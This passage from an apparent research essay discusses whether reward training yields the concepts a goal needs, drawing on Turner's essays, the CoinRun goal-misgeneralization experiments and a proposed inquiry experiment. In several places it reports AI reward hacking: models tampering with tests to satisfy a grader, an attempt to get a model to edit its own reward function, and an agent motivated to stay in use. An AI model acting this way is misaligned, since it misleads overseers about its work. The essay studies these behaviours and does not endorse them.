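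Proofs show that certain reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the best policy, as the second premise requires. Turner objects that these proofs rely on conditions that real agents can't meet. An agent that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself. Trying every action in a video game would be harmless, but the cliff walk shows that it can take far too long.

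Turner later limited the essay to model-free methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions. The replies raise several further issues:

- *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts Turner's point about current training methods but adds that researchers also exert selection pressure. They keep the algorithms that achieve high reward and discard the rest. One commenter doubts that this pressure is strong enough to produce systems that care about reward.
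- In a comment thread, *I think fewer other people were making this mistake than you expect*, one participant thinks that most researchers already understand the point. The reply cites *Reward is enough* as evidence that they don't.
- *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from December 2025, argues that several quite different motivations could earn the maximum reward, so selection can't decide between them.

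The first reply suggests a broader version of the strong claim, in which optimization pressure includes researchers' efforts. If an agent fails to form a concept, someone will add a novelty bonus, ownership targets or easier levels until it succeeds. This may well be how most progress happens. But the researchers succeed by changing the feedback, as they should if the restricted claim is right, and they usually have some idea of what the agent is missing.

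The comment thread conflates the question of which abilities an agent needs to maximize reward with the question of whether trained agents care about reward. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about the first, and it could be right even if trained agents never care about reward.

The behavioral selection model is the most useful of the three for predicting concepts. In its main example, a coding agent gets reward for passing tests and for getting high scores from a second model that grades its work. The agent could do equally well by seeking reward, by seeking a long-term goal that requires it to stay in use, or by following a set of narrow habits. Which of these develops depends partly on what is simplest for the network to represent and partly on what the agent happens to try. The post suggests that many current models finish training without learning to cheat in ways that would have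 increased their reward, because they never tried them.

The same post gives a reason to expect better results from varied training. An agent with a patchwork of habits will keep meeting tasks that none of them fits. If it also has a more general pattern that works on the new task, training will strengthen that pattern each time. A general concept could displace a collection of proxies in this way, but only if the training tasks are varied enough to make the proxies fail. According to the post, it is quite plausible that the tasks won't be that varied.

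Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025). Anthropic had tried to lead a model step by step toward editing its own reward function, but the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for the original essay but concedes one mistake in it. The essay assumed that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, but a language model has already read about it, so training can strengthen a concept the model already has. A commenter adds that models like OpenAI's o3 do seem to pursue something like completing the task as the grader would judge it, even by tampering with tests. The evidence that o3 increasingly favored its grader during training also suggests this.

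### Running past the coin

The video game CoinRun is a simple test of what happens when two concepts earn the same reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents often missed it and ran on to the end of the level.

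Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and got the same result. When they put the coin in the middle of the level, the agent typically ignored it and scored poorly. It could still avoid enemies and cross obstacles, so most of its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it had learned to use them to reach the end.

This happened because the training feedback did not favor the coin over the right-hand wall, not because the agents had too little training. *CoinRun* (2023), which followed the same approach, trained its standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. Another 200 million steps on levels of the same kind would not have helped, because going to the coin and going to the wall would have earned exactly the same reward on all of them. The agents learned the training task well, so the feedback was clearly learnable, and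 the restricted claim's usual explanation doesn't apply either.

Agents ran past the coin much less often in tests if its position had varied during training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels, and found that the effect grew with the share. Shah and colleagues found that even a small range of positions could be enough. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins in the other 80 percent too.

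The likely reason is that running to the wall no longer always worked. Once some coins lay a little before the end or on a different ledge, an agent that responded to the sight of a coin would have earned more reward than one that only ran right. Even a crude response would have helped, so training could strengthen it. The agent then applied the concept to the rest of the level without further training, probably because a coin looks the same wherever it is.

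A defender of the strong claim could reply that the original agents had every concept their goal required. If the goal is to earn reward on the training levels, no agent needs to care about coins, and the first premise was false of the coin. This reply is fair, but it makes the strong claim much less interesting. Optimization would produce the concepts that the reward requires in training situations, which may not be the ones the designers' goal requires. To get the intended concept, the designers would have to guess which proxies could replace it and include training situations in which those proxies fail.

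The experiments also don't show that the original agents lacked a concept of a coin. Their networks might have represented the coin without using it to choose a direction, much as Leela's network can find a winning sacrifice and then play a safe move. Probing the networks for the coin's position and then changing the activations that encode it would help settle this.

*CoinRun* describes an algorithm called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") that corrected the proxy without any further information about reward. It trained first on the standard levels and then on levels with the coin elsewhere, and it learned to go for the coin. So a learner can sometimes benefit from seeing situations where two possible goals call for different actions, even if nobody tells it which goal is right. However, ACE's designers built it for this kind of problem, and it only had to choose between two simple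 features of the screen.

### Concepts from deliberate inquiry

The best reply for the strong claim is that a sufficiently capable system can notice that it lacks a concept and look for it, rather than waiting for training to provide it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model's most important omission was reflection and deliberation.

Arbital explains why such a system wouldn't need a separate reward for curiosity, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine can still do science, as long as it understands as well as we do that some investigations will produce knowledge it can use later. If an outsider can work out that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, so can an intelligent paperclip maker.

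Nim illustrates what inquiry could add. A player who had never heard of the nim-sum could work backward from the empty board, list the lost positions on small boards, and look for a pattern. They might guess the rule, test it on a larger board, and then prove it, without needing a reward for knowing part of it. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete theory of the game, with a proof, in 1901. Language models have recently proved long-standing conjectures, which suggests that they can already do some work of this kind.

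But a system first has to acquire the ability to inquire. Language models learned a lot about it from human writing, and reward training then improved it on problems they could sometimes solve. Both sources provide plenty of learnable feedback, so the two claims might apply at different stages. A system could need learnable feedback to become good at inquiry, and afterward be able to form concepts that reward alone could never have taught it.

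Inquiry also creates feedback of its own. Each solved board in the Nim example tests the current guess, and each checked step of a proof shows whether the argument still holds. A supporter of the restricted claim could therefore say that inquiry works by breaking one unlearnable problem into many learnable ones. That seems right, but it would change the restricted claim considerably, because the feedback would no longer have to come from the goal, and many goals that now look unlearnable could be learnable.

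Another difficulty is that inquiry can provide the concepts a goal requires, but it doesn't ensure that the system has the goal its designers intended. A system will investigate whatever helps with the goal it actually pursues. If a very intelligent CoinRun agent had learned to aim for the end of the level instead of the coin, it would use its intelligence to get there faster. It might study enemies and jumps in great detail and still have no reason to pick up the coin.

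Inquiry may also change the concepts in which the goal was stated. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that a machine that wants paperclips would have to keep translating that everyday concept into its improving physics, which would take some effort. The essay expects that in rich, competitive environments such a machine would lose to systems that value intelligence itself. If so, strong selection would favor inquiry but might not preserve the original goal. A commenter objects that ants succeed because they are well tuned to their environments, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The essay offers no experiments, but it lists several findings that would count against its argument, such as capable models keeping their exact training targets as their understanding of the world changes.

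To support the reply from inquiry, researchers would need a task that requires a concept the system has never encountered. Nim won't do, because the rule for winning it is in language models' training data. They could instead invent a game with a short rule for winning that depends on parity, and keep that rule secret. They would give the system the game's instructions, a simulator and plenty of time, and reward it only for perfect play on large boards, which none of its early attempts should achieve. A second copy would get the same number of games and amount of computation, but only ordinary reward training, with no chance to take notes or design experiments.

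If the first copy alone found the rule, and it then played perfectly on boards larger than any it had studied, that would be strong evidence that inquiry can produce a concept where reward fails. The researchers should then take away its notes. If its play got much worse, the concept was in the notes rather than in the network. If it still played well, they could look for the concept in its activations and test whether altering those activations changed its moves.

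A further version of the experiment could remove the small boards from the simulator, so that the system had no easy cases to learn from. If it then failed, inquiry would seem to depend on intermediate feedback, just as training does. The strong claim also has to cover goals for which no simulator exists and experts disagree, such as choosing good research projects. A system with such a goal would have to find a way to check its progress before it could use inquiry to form the concepts it lacked.
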